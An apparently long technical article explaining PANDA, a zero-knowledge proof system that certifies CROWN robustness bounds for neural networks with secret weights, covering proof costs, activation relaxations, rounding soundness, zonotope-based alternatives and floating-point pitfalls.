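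If the claimed product were wrong, the sum would almost certainly be wrong too, and the owner would have to send a false quadratic to match it. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random k reveals the false quadratic unless k is one of those points. The chance of that is negligible because PANDA works in a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements. In practice, a hash of the owner's earlier messages can replace the checker's random choices, so the owner can produce the whole proof alone.

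For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, the sum has 1,024 terms. Ten binary digits identify each term, so the sum-check takes ten rounds, one for each digit, and in each round the prover sends a quadratic polynomial. Thaler shows that once the prover has computed the product of two n × n matrices, proving it takes on the order of n² further operations, or roughly a million for this matrix. Ordinary multiplication takes about n³ operations, or roughly a billion.

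The messages in this exchange reveal combinations of secret numbers, such as the 2.625 above. A zero-knowledge version masks the messages with random values, but PANDA's released code leaves out this masking.

PANDA handles signs and comparisons with lookups, and it needs only the ReLU table to split A into positive and negative parts. For each entry, the owner shows that the table contains two pairs. The first is the entry and its positive part, and the second is the entry and its negative part, both negated. For the entry −1, the pairs are (−1, 0) and (1, 1), so its positive part is 0 and its negative part is −1.

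### Checking the lines

The prover must still prove that each pair of lines encloses the activation function. Testing some points with lookups isn't enough, because the function might cross a line between the tested points.

For ReLU, the owner proves two equations for the upper line, that it meets ReLU at l and at r. ReLU is convex, so a straight line between two points on its graph can't pass below the graph between them. In the example, 0.8125·z + 0.24375 equals 0 at −0.3 and 1.3 at 1.3, as required. For the lower line, the owner proves that the intercept is 0 and that the slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0. The slope is therefore 0 or 1, and both of these lines lie on or below ReLU everywhere.

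The same equations work whether the neuron is always on, always off, or neither. The owner never has to declare which case applies, and the checker doesn't learn how many neurons fall into each.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, need more work. Both are S-shaped, curving upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. For the upper line over an interval with a negative left end, CROWN considers the line that passes through the left end of the curve, (l, σ(l)), and is tangent to the curve at some point τ further right. It finds τ by binary search because τ has no simple formula. If τ lies inside the interval, CROWN uses that line, and otherwise it uses the line joining the two ends of the curve. If the whole interval lies to the right of 0, PANDA's version uses the tangent at the midpoint. Reflecting the curve gives the rules for the lower line.

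This search is quick in ordinary code. Zhong and colleagues ran it in less than a millisecond for all the neurons in a tanh network with two hidden layers of width 1,024. It would be slow inside a proof, because every step of the binary search would need its own lookups and comparisons for every neuron. PANDA therefore leaves the search out of the proof and only checks the result, much as FairProof leaves out its search for representative points.

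The owner proves that the lines are valid and lead to the claimed bound, but not that CROWN would have chosen them. Any valid lines give a true bound, so this makes no difference to the checker, and the owner can use better lines. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, optimises the lower slopes for ReLU. PANDA can support it by replacing the equation a(a − 1) = 0 with a range proof that a lies between 0 and 1. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) tune the lines around the sigmoid in a similar way, because fixed lines can be too loose. An owner could run such an optimisation in private for as long as necessary without adding to the proof, as long as the resulting lines pass PANDA's test.

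PANDA checks one neuron at a time, so this flexibility covers only relaxations that bound each neuron on its own. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) distinguishes these from relaxations that bound several neurons together, which would need a different test.

### The four-point test for S-shaped activations

Suppose the owner claims that the line h(z) = a·z + b lies above the curve σ(z) from l to r. The line is valid if the minimum of the gap h(z) − σ(z) on this interval is at least 0. A smooth function reaches its minimum on an interval either at an end or at a point where its slope is zero. The slope of the gap is a − σ′(z), which is zero exactly where the curve has the same slope as the line.

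An S-shaped curve gets steeper until z = 0, where its slope is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh, and then gets flatter. If a is positive and below this maximum slope, the curve has slope a at exactly two points, p to the left of 0 and q to the right. (If a equals the maximum, both points are 0.) Checking l, r, and whichever of p and q lie inside the interval is therefore enough to confirm that the line is valid on the whole interval. Zhong and colleagues call p and q tangency points, although the line may not touch the curve at either.

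The difficulty is that p or q may lie outside the interval, where a valid line can pass below the curve. A direct test would need to establish which case applies, and if the owner declared the case openly, the checker would learn something about l and r. These values come from the secret weights, and a large network would leak such facts for thousands of neurons. Zhong and colleagues avoid the declaration with conditions that have the same form in every case:

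- The line is at or above the curve at l, at r, and at p.
- (r − q)·(h(q) − σ(q)) ≥ 0.

If q is less than r, the first factor of the product is positive, so the line must be at or above the curve at q. If q equals r, the product is 0, and the check at r already covers the point. If q is greater than r, it lies outside the interval and cannot affect whether the line is valid. The product still requires the line to be at or below the curve at q, but CROWN's lines always meet this requirement. In this case, CROWN's line joins the two ends of the curve, so it meets the curve at r. The curve is steeper than the line from r to q, so the line stays at or below it.

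Three lines proposed as upper bounds on tanh show how the product works:

| Interval | Proposed line | q | r − q | Gap at q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.687z + 0.125 | 0.632 | 0.868 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 to 0.2 | 0.649z + 0.068 | 0.682 | −0.482 | −0.083 | 0.040 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.603z | 0.741 | 0.759 | −0.183 | −0.139 |

CROWN would choose the lines in the first two rows, and both pass. In the second row, the line is below the curve at q, but q lies outside the interval, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. The line in the last row is invalid because it dips below the curve inside the interval, and it fails because the product is negative. It would pass if the test checked only the ends of the interval, where the line meets the curve.

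The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they reject some valid lines. For example, a line that lies well above the curve fails if q is beyond r and the line is still above the curve at q. This has little effect on honest owners, because all the lines that CROWN selects pass, as does any valid upper line that touches the curve at q when q is inside the interval.

For each upper line, the owner looks up the value of the activation at four points and its slope at two, and gives six range proofs. The lower line needs the same number of lookups and proofs. The condition at p is redundant. The gap grows until p and shrinks from p to q, so if p lies inside the interval, the gap at p is at least as large as the gap at l, which the owner has already checked. Dropping this condition would save several lookups per neuron. Zhong and colleagues suggest a smaller saving for the sigmoid and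 tanh, where the owner needs to look up only one of the slopes because p is always −q.

### What the checker still learns

The proof hides the weights, the intervals and the lines, but x0, ε, C, u, the activation functions and the size of every layer are public. Anyone can calculate the number of weights from the layer sizes. For example, the largest network in Zhong and colleagues' tests has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs, so it has about 2.9 million weights. If the owner uses the same commitment for several claims, the checker also knows that they concern the same network, which the checker usually wants to know.

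The claim being proved can also reveal information about the secret weights. In the example, a proof that g ≤ 0 shows only that CROWN's bound is at or below 0. If the owner published the tightest provable claim, g ≤ −0.05, the checker would learn the result of a calculation on those weights. Publishing the largest provable ε would also reveal such a result. As with FairProof's certificates, the proof reveals less if the parties agree in advance on the limit for g and the value of ε.

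Padding the network with dummy neurons hides its exact size, but the published dimensions still set an upper limit, and the owner has to generate a proof for the padded network. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that hides the architecture itself for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Earlier proof systems for these networks disclosed details such as the number and order of the layers and the connections that skip layers. In the new system, the owner commits to the architecture as well as the weights, then proves that the committed architecture is valid. Proving 64 runs of VGG16, a well-known image network, in one batch took only 30% longer than with the leading system that reveals the architecture.

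*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a graph of matrix operations. The owner first produces a proof that follows this graph, then publishes only a second, much shorter proof that the first one is valid. The checker never sees the first proof, so the graph stays hidden. In January 2026, Cong and colleagues released zkSMART, which instead records the architecture in matrices that are mostly zeros. The dimensions of these matrices depend on the number of weight matrices in the network, not on the number of individual weights. Cong and colleagues report that zkSMART generates proofs faster than the 2025 system for deep networks, and that it can scale to networks of up to a billion parameters.

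These three systems prove ordinary runs of a network. A run of CROWN also consists of matrix operations and lookups, so the same methods could probably hide the architecture in a robustness proof, but there would be more operations to hide. For a four-layer network, an ordinary run multiplies a matrix by a vector four times, while CROWN's substitution step alone multiplies two matrices 12 times, six for the upper bounds and six for the lower.

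## What a CROWN proof costs as networks grow

An ordinary run of the largest network in PANDA's tests takes 2.9 million multiplications, one per weight, while running CROWN on it takes about 5.4 billion. But most of those multiplications happen outside the proof, and proving time depends far more on the number of lookups.

### Counting the operations

The network has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. To bound one of these layers, CROWN carries a matrix with 1,024 rows back to the input, whereas an ordinary run of the network carries a single vector forward.

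| Values to bound | Matrix products | Multiplications (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | none | 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 1,024 × 1,024 × 784 | 822 |
| Third hidden layer | 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 and 1,024 × 1,024 × 784 | 1,896 |
| Margin between two classes | one row through every layer | 3 |

These add up to 2.72 billion multiplications for the upper bounds. The lower bounds need the same number, bringing the total to 5.44 billion, or 1,870 times as many as an ordinary run.

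The general limit for m layers of n neurons is on the order of m²n³, or about 17 billion for m = 4 and n = 1,024. The actual count is lower mainly because the limit is for an output as wide as the hidden layers, while the claim here has a single row. The formula is more useful for predicting growth. Doubling a network's width quadruples the number of weights but multiplies CROWN's computation by eight.

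The owner must also split every version of the matrix A by sign, which takes two lookups per entry. These matrices have 11.1 million entries over both directions, so the splits take 22.2 million lookups. Rounding adds about 23 million more, for range proofs on the remainders, if the owner rounds each new entry of A once after every relaxation and substitution.

Many of the lookups for the splits are avoidable. The negative part of A is A minus its positive part, so after one lookup has fixed the positive part, a linear equation gives the negative part with very little computation. The upper and lower passes for each layer also start from the same weight matrix, which the owner needs to split only once. These two changes would leave about 8.2 million lookups. Xue and colleagues found that redundant checks made up as much as 48.7% of all constraints in circuits for ordinary runs of networks,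 and that removing them cut proving time by up to 72.8%.

### Why proving a matrix product takes less work than computing it

The proof doesn't repeat the 5.4 billion multiplications, because PANDA confirms the results with Thaler's random tests. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a different test that fits in one line. To confirm that Y = XW, where Y has b columns, the test takes a random number z and requires

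Σᵢⱼ z^(ib+j)·Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ z^(ib)·Xᵢₖ)·(Σⱼ z^j·Wₖⱼ).

If Y is the true product, the two sides are equal for every z. If any entry of Y is wrong, they are different polynomials in z and almost certainly have different values at a random z from a large field. The right-hand side uses each entry of X and W once and needs only one multiplication of secret numbers for each k.

Wang applies this to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. One of its matrix products, with dimensions 24 × 7,168 × 512, involves 88 million multiplications. Checking them one by one would take about 88 million constraints, while using the identity takes on the order of 3.8 million.

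A proof can be slow even with a good identity. Wang's proof of this single product took 204,138 seconds, more than two days, on a desktop computer. About 95% of that time went to proofs about the weight matrix, and the owner can reuse those proofs for later inputs.

### Measured times

Zhong and colleagues ran each test on one core of an AMD EPYC 9575F processor with up to 72 GiB of memory. They tried up to 100 queries per network, each a check of whether the network is robust around one input, and timed PANDA only on the queries that CROWN had already certified. The times and proof sizes below are their measurements on networks that classify MNIST digits. The operation counts follow from their published algorithm and assume a claim that compares two classes.

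| Hidden layers | Activation | CROWN multiplications (millions) | Lookups for sign splits (millions) | Proving (s) | Checking (s) | Proof (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | ReLU | 0.03 | 0.07 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 1 of 1,024 | ReLU | 1.6 | 3.2 | 41.7 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 2 of 1,024 | ReLU | 1,648 | 10.6 | 101.6 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 3 of 1,024 | ReLU | 5,442 | 22.2 | 226.1 | 9.6 | 17 |
| 3 of 1,024 | Sigmoid | 5,442 | 22.2 | 327.5 | 14.1 | 31 |
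| 3 of 1,024 | Tanh | 5,442 | 22.2 | 333.9 | 14.3 | 32 |

Adding a second hidden layer of 1,024 neurons increases the multiplications a thousandfold, but proving takes only 2.4 times as long. Adding a third roughly doubles the lookups and the proving time, while the multiplications more than triple. Small differences between proving times in the table mean little, since another network with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, trained to resist attacks, took 172 seconds instead of 226 even though its proof contains the same operations.

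Keeping the weights secret takes extra time for both the owner and the checker. On the largest networks, CROWN itself runs in less than half a second, but the owner takes 500 to 700 times as long to produce the proof. Checking the proof for the ReLU network takes 9.6 seconds, while someone who had the weights could run CROWN in 0.44 seconds.

Zhong and colleagues also measured where the time goes, using five queries on each of six networks with two hidden layers. Lookups took between 62% and 98% of the proving time. For the ReLU network with layers of 1,024 neurons, the average proof took 107 seconds:

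- Lookups took 66 seconds.
- Commitments took 16 seconds.
- Ordinary computation, including the run of CROWN in integer arithmetic, took 16 seconds.
- Proofs of matrix products took 8.5 seconds.

Lookups account for an even larger share of proving time in small networks, because much of the time they take is fixed. A network with 20 hidden neurons takes 23 seconds to prove, although CROWN itself runs in about a tenth of a millisecond. Similarly, the four-point test for sigmoid adds 28 to 36 seconds per hidden layer compared with ReLU, whether the layer has 20 neurons or 1,024. This is likely because the prover has to process the whole public table, which has thousands of rows, for each batch of lookups, however small.

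Fixed overhead also explains why PANDA has only a modest advantage on tiny networks. On the Adult network with ten hidden neurons, PANDA took 34.9 seconds, about half of FairProof's total time, but its proof was about 200 times larger than FairProof's.

### Queries that CROWN could not certify

The timings cover only successful queries, and the success rate varied widely. On the MNIST networks, CROWN certified between 93 and 100 queries each. The other benchmarks come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for robustness verifiers, and Zhong and colleagues ran 100 queries on each:

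| Benchmark | What the network does | Hidden layers | Queries certified | Proving (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP medical | Sorts medical questions into high and low risk | 1 of 128 | 54 | 23.0 |
| LunarLander | Chooses safe actions for a lunar lander | 2 of 64 | 18 | 36.6 |
| SafeNLP robot detection | Decides whether a person or a machine wrote a text | 1 of 128 | 3 | 20.3 |

PANDA proved every claim that CROWN certified, so the proof system did not cause these failures. These networks are also small enough to prove in well under a minute. The counts don't separate cases where the network wasn't robust from cases where CROWN's bounds were too loose. In both cases the owner has no certified claim to prove, and more computing power for the proof system would not change that.

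The high rate on MNIST also depends on the radius ε. CROWN can certify almost any input that the network classifies with a clear margin if ε is small enough, and none if ε is large enough.

### The missing zero-knowledge layer

All of PANDA's times come from the released code, which omits masking, so its proofs do not hide the weights. Each opening of a weight matrix gives the checker one weighted sum of the secret weights, and a checker with enough of these sums could solve for the weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a system for language models that also lacks masking, and estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

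Zhong and colleagues warn against using their released code to protect confidential weights. Based on other proof systems, they expect masking to lengthen proving by only a small constant factor, but they have not measured this for PANDA.

The estimate is plausible. Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that does hide the weights. Per weight used and per token (a word or piece of a word), FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on models that use all their weights for every token. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that masking doesn't have to add much time. Until someone times a masked version of PANDA, 226 seconds is best treated as a lower estimate for a proof that keeps the weights secret.

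### Comparison with proofs of ordinary runs

Proofs that a network produced a particular output have reached much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers rather than single tokens, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. With the work spread over several machines, it reaches 1,855 tokens per minute.

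Solberg's system took 92.5 seconds on a single GPU to prove a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. FlashProve covers a model that has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

Qwen2.5-32B has about 11,000 times as many weights as PANDA's largest network. Hardware explains part of the gap, since Zhong and colleagues used one processor core and most of the language-model systems use GPUs. Ordinary robustness verifiers also handle much larger networks than PANDA, whose largest has 3,072 hidden neurons. Singh and colleagues report that incomplete verifiers can handle millions.

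Proof systems for language models also spend most of their time outside the matrix products. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), on proofs of how a model was trained, the softmax function takes 56% to 64% of proving time on four models with more than a billion weights each. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The linear layers take only 4 to 6 seconds in total. *NanoZK* (2026) also finds that attention, the part of a language model that uses softmax, is the bottleneck.

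### Why larger models are harder for CROWN

The number of weights alone is not a serious obstacle. In a fully connected network with m layers, splitting signs takes about 2m lookups per weight, whatever the width. A network with 100 layers of 16,384 neurons has 27 billion weights, so the splits would need about 5.3 trillion lookups. Solberg's largest proof, for 16,384 tokens, contained about 700 billion lookups and took 398 seconds. At the same rate, the splits would take about 50 minutes on one GPU. This estimate leaves out rounding and masking, and CROWN's coefficients may not fit in the small numbers that make Solberg's system fast.

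Modern language models, however, are transformers rather than fully connected networks. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, which makes ordinary runs efficient but doesn't shrink CROWN's matrices. Each matrix has a row for each value CROWN bounds and a column for each value in an earlier layer. Suppose a transformer represents each token by 5,000 numbers and reads 4,096 tokens. One layer then contains about 20 million values, and a matrix linking two such layers has about 4 × 10¹⁴ entries. That one matrix would be about 700 times as large as the entire record of Solberg's largest proof, which has about 6 × 10¹¹ entries.

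Some of these entries are zero, because a token in such a model can't affect earlier ones. Shorter texts also help, since the size of the matrices grows with the square of the number of tokens. But for long texts, an owner would need a method that doesn't store full matrices. Interval bounds would take only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run, but they would prove far fewer claims.

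### Attention needs a different relaxation

PANDA's tests cover activation functions that take one number. Attention also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so no line in one variable can enclose the result. A plane can. If x lies between l_x and r_x, and y between l_y and r_y, then (r_x − x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Expanding this gives an upper bound on the product:

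xy ≤ r_x·y + l_y·x − r_x·l_y.

This would be easy to add to a proof. The coefficients are bounds the owner has already committed to, so the owner would only need to prove that the plane uses them. Softmax is also manageable, since it consists of exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so a line through the two ends of either curve lies above it, by the same argument as for ReLU.

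These bounds can be very loose. When x and y both range from −1 to 1, the plane is y − x + 1, which reaches 3 at x = −1 and y = 1. The true product is −1 at that point and never exceeds 1 over the whole range. A transformer contains many such products in every layer, and later layers build on the resulting bounds.

### Loose bounds in deep networks

Bounds can loosen quickly even without attention. One example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and a chain of hidden layers with two neurons each. Each layer computes ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), and the next layer recovers y as ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). The output is therefore x at any depth, and its true maximum is 1.

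Suppose CROWN has found that y lies between −U and U. Since r = |l|, its rule sets the lower slope to 1. The upper line for ReLU(y) is y/2 + U/2, and the lower line for ReLU(−y) is −y, so

ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) ≤ (y/2 + U/2) + y = 1.5y + U/2.

When y reaches its upper bound U, the right-hand side is 2U. The lower bound doubles in the same way. CROWN starts with U = 1, so after ten hidden layers its upper bound is 1,024.

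In this network, using a lower line with slope 0 solves the problem completely. The upper bound becomes y/2 + U/2, which never exceeds U, so the bound stays at 1 through any number of layers. PANDA also accepts this slope.

But the owner can adjust only the lower lines for ReLU. In the earlier example with two inputs, the line above ReLU(z₂) is already the lowest that covers the whole interval, so proving robustness at ε = 0.45 would require either a relaxation that considers several neurons together or a complete verifier that splits the problem into cases.

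## Azkaban and the rounding problem

An accepted PANDA proof shows only that a set of rounded integers satisfies the constraints. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that this implies robustness, even for the quantized network. Azkaban, another system from 2026, deals with the rounding inside the proof. Rounding on the hardware that runs the network is a separate problem that also affects ordinary robustness verifiers.

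### One set of weights, three networks

The same weights can define three slightly different functions:

- **The network in real arithmetic** computes every sum and product exactly. The argument that CROWN's bounds are valid is about this network.
- **The quantized network** has integer weights and also rounds its intermediate results. The owner commits to these integer weights.
- **The floating-point network** is the one that people normally use. Its numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, and the hardware rounds after almost every operation.

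Floating-point results depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, a common format with 24 significant binary digits, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding the 1 last gives the correct sum, 1.

The three networks assign most inputs to the same class, but they can disagree where two scores nearly tie. This matters because a robustness claim has to hold everywhere in the box, including the point where the scores are closest.

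### How rounding can make a bound false

In the worked example, CROWN's upper line for ReLU(z₂) was 0.8125·z + 0.24375 on the interval from −0.3 to 1.3. Suppose the proof stores numbers with four fractional bits, so every number is a multiple of 1/16. The slope is exactly 13/16, but the intercept is 3.9/16 and must be rounded to 3/16 or 4/16. A valid upper line must be at least 0 at the left end of the interval and at least 1.3 at the right end.

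| Intercept | Height at −0.3 | Height at 1.3 | Valid upper line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24375 (exact) | 0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.1875 (rounded down) | −0.05625 | 1.24375 | No |
| 0.25 (rounded up) | 0.00625 | 1.30625 | Yes |

An owner could use the rounded-down line to prove a false claim, for example that the second class's score never exceeds 1.25. The claim would pass because the line never rises above 1.24375 on this interval, but the input (1.4, 0.1) gives a score of 1.3. Rounding up gives a limit of 1.30625, which is true but slightly loose.

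This example illustrates the danger, but no one has found this fault in PANDA's code. PANDA uses more bits, and its test requires the line to meet ReLU at both ends of the interval. But for most intervals, no line with rounded coefficients does so exactly, so the test has to tolerate some rounding error. A safer test would require the line to be at or above ReLU at both ends. Because ReLU is convex, the line would then be at or above it throughout the interval.

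PANDA's published rule for rescaling numbers always rounds down, which is safe for a lower bound but unsafe for an upper bound. Rounding up would take no extra work to prove. To divide 1,000 by 16 and round up, the owner supplies q = 63 and r = 8, and proves that 1,000 = 16q − r with r between 0 and 15.

The safe direction for rounding a coefficient, however, depends on the sign of the value it multiplies. With four fractional bits, the coefficient 0.3 rounds to 0.25 or 0.3125. If x lies between 1 and 2, the largest value of 0.3x is 0.6, and rounding the coefficient down gives 0.5, which is too low. If x lies between −2 and −1, the largest value is −0.3, and rounding the coefficient up gives −0.3125, which is also too low. Since a value inside a network can have either sign, no fixed direction is always safe.

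### PANDA's evidence

Zhong and colleagues measured how far PANDA's output bounds differ from those of ordinary CROWN, and call the difference drift. These are some of their results:

| Network | Bits | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 1,024, ReLU | 14 | −0.01% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 1,024, sigmoid | 14 | 1.66% |
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 1,024, sigmoid | 14 | 2.48% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 1,024, tanh | 14 | 1.83% |
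| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 1,024, tanh | 14 | 6.33% |
| Adult (from FairProof), layers of 8 and 2, ReLU | 8 | −12.60% |

Drift is tiny for the large ReLU network and increases with depth for sigmoid and tanh networks. Zhong and colleagues say it stays within single-digit percentages, but the Adult network is an exception. That figure comes from a single query at 8 bits, and they expect more bits to reduce drift.

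Rounding also never made PANDA reject a claim that CROWN had certified. Accepting a false claim is the more dangerous error, but these tests were unlikely to reveal one because they covered only claims that CROWN had certified. Running PANDA on the others, such as the 46 SafeNLP medical queries that CROWN could not certify, would have shown whether rounding ever turns a failure into an acceptance.

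Even that test would reveal little about a dishonest owner's network, because the owner can choose weights that make rounding errors large. For example, a network could have one input x between 0 and 1 and three layers with weights 256, 1/16 and 1/16, with a ReLU after each of the first two. No value is negative, so the ReLUs have no effect and the network computes 256 · x/16/16 = x, which reaches 1 at x = 1. With four fractional bits, the quantized network represents all three weights exactly, and at x = 1 it also computes the values 256, 16 and 1 exactly.

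But CROWN works backwards, so it multiplies the last two weights first. Their product is 1/256, which rounds down to 0, and multiplying by 256 still gives 0. The rounded calculation therefore gives a false upper bound of 0, since both the real and the quantized network output 1. Rounding up would turn 1/256 into 1/16 and give an upper bound of 16, which is true but nearly useless.

PANDA would handle this network correctly because it can choose a separate scale for each matrix. However, an owner could put one very large number in the same matrix as the small ones that matter, forcing a coarse scale on all of them. With 14 bits, any entry below about 1/16,000 of the largest is smaller than one unit. Zhong and colleagues report no tests on networks built to exploit rounding, so their drift figures describe ordinary networks and are not an upper bound on the drift a dishonest owner could cause.

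A related weakness has already allowed attacks on other private audits. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied protocols that certify a secret model's accuracy or fairness on a fixed dataset. By engineering the training data, they got a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data, though it scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as intended, but the attack exploited an assumption that the proof did not cover.

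### Zonotopes

To rule out such errors, the protocol has to account for every rounding step in the bounds. Zhong and colleagues report that Azkaban, by Das, Ng and colleagues (2026), does this by proving that an incomplete verifier called DeepZono ran correctly and using fixed-point interval analysis to guarantee that quantization cannot make the result unsound.

DeepZono, also called DeepZ, is part of ETH Zurich's *ERAN*, a toolkit for verifying neural networks. It encloses the values in a network in a zonotope, which expresses each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms that range from −1 to 1. In the worked example, with ε = 0.4, the inputs are

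x₁ = 1 + 0.4e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.4e₂.

The verifier passes this representation through the network and checks whether the resulting zonotope satisfies the claim, as *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) explains. The matrix multiplications introduce no looseness:

z₁ = 1.5 + 0.4e₁ + 0.4e₂ and z₂ = 0.5 + 0.4e₁ − 0.4e₂.

A value's limits are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This gives 0.7 to 2.3 for z₁ and −0.3 to 1.3 for z₂, the same as before. Unlike separate intervals, the formulas also record that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same e₁ and e₂. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) contrasts this with optimisation methods that treat each neuron independently.

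Like CROWN, DeepZono treats a ReLU exactly if its input, between l and r, cannot change sign. If l < 0 < r, the value becomes

λz + μ + μe, where λ = r/(r − l) and μ = −l·r/(2(r − l)),

and e is a new noise term. As e goes from −1 to 1, this covers the band between two parallel lines, λz and λz + 2μ. The upper line is the same as CROWN's, and the lower one passes through the origin with the same slope.

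In the example, z₁ stays the same. For z₂, λ = 0.8125 and μ = 0.121875, so

ReLU(z₂) is enclosed by 0.528125 + 0.325e₁ − 0.325e₂ + 0.121875e₃.

Subtracting z₁ gives the margin:

g = −0.971875 − 0.075e₁ − 0.725e₂ + 0.121875e₃.

Its maximum is −0.971875 + 0.075 + 0.725 + 0.121875 = −0.05, exactly CROWN's bound.

The two methods often give different bounds in deeper networks because CROWN can vary the slope of its lower line, while DeepZono uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin, the algorithm that CROWN improved on. But CROWN doesn't always give the better bound. In the earlier chain of ten hidden layers, its default rule gave a bound of 1,024, while the zonotope bound grows by a factor of only 1.5 per layer, to about 58.

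For sigmoid and tanh, DeepZono takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and r and draws a line with that slope through each end of the curve. Between l and r, an S-shaped curve is at least as steep as at its flatter end, so it rises at least as fast as the lines and stays between them. A proof of this relaxation only has to cover the two ends, so it doesn't need PANDA's four-point test. However, the resulting band can be much wider. For tanh between −1.5 and 1.5, its height is 1.27, about five times that of CROWN's.

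### Accounting for every rounding step

Zhong and colleagues describe Azkaban's interval analysis only briefly, but the standard technique represents each number as a pair of integers, one at or below the exact value and one at or above it. With four fractional bits, for example, 0.4 becomes 6 and 7, which stand for 6/16 and 7/16. Every operation rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between them. Multiplying two pairs takes the smallest and largest of the possible products as the new bounds, because negative numbers can change which products those are.

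Applying this to the zonotope in the worked example gives these upper limits on the margin:

| Calculation | Upper limit on the margin | Proves robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | −0.05 | Yes |
| 8 fractional bits, rounded outwards | −0.031 | Yes |
| 4 fractional bits, rounded outwards | 0.313 | No |

The true maximum is −0.2, so all three limits are correct. With too few bits, the owner fails to prove a true claim but still can't prove a false one. A dishonest owner who chooses weights with large rounding errors would only widen the intervals and make the claim harder to prove.

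These limits apply to the committed weights in exact arithmetic. The quantized network also rounds as it runs, so a proof about that network must widen the intervals further. For example, if the network rounds a value down to a multiple of 1/256, the proof must reduce that value's lower limit by 1/256. Zhong and colleagues do not specify which of these networks Azkaban's guarantee covers. They suggest that Azkaban's analysis could be adapted to PANDA.

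The PANDA paper also reports that PANDA proves faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs, but it gives no times, proof sizes or model sizes for Azkaban. The operation counts for zonotopes don't obviously explain such a difference. For PANDA's largest network, a zonotope takes about 2.7 billion multiplications, half as many as CROWN, because a single pass gives both upper and lower bounds. It also needs the absolute values of about 5.6 million coefficients, whereas CROWN's sign splits take 22.2 million lookups. Interval analysis at least doubles the work on matrices, since every coefficient becomes two numbers, but that would only bring the multiplications back to about CROWN's level. The underlying proof systems may therefore account for much of the difference.

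### Networks that fail only in floating point

Even a sound proof about the integers may not describe the network people use. Several research groups have found that ordinary verifiers, which have full access to the weights, certified networks that failed when run in floating point.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier itself calculates in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network actually produces, which can vary from run to run. They argue that all the leading verifiers they know of lack practical soundness. To demonstrate this, they built networks that change their behaviour based on features they detect in the hardware and software they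 run on, such as the order and precision of floating-point operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

A simple network of this kind could contain a neuron that adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the neuron always gives 1, and the later layers can be set to produce the normal classification when they receive that value. On hardware that adds the numbers in the order given, the neuron gives 0, and the later layers can produce a different classification. If the verifier adds the 1 last, no rounding takes place, so even careful outward rounding gives an interval from 1 to 1. The verifier then correctly certifies the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network fails. A network can also be built to change its classification depending on the precision used. In 16-bit floating point, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 2,048, 1 and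 −2,048 in that order gives 0. The same sum gives 1 in single precision.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants can be sound in theory but unsound in practice. Azkaban's method belongs to this family. The guarantee that Zhong and colleagues attribute to it concerns quantization, so that guarantee wouldn't rule out a floating-point switch of this kind.

One solution is to deploy the quantized network itself. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no number grows too large for its format, so a sound proof about the quantized network would also cover the deployed one. The owner would have to accept any loss of accuracy that quantization causes.

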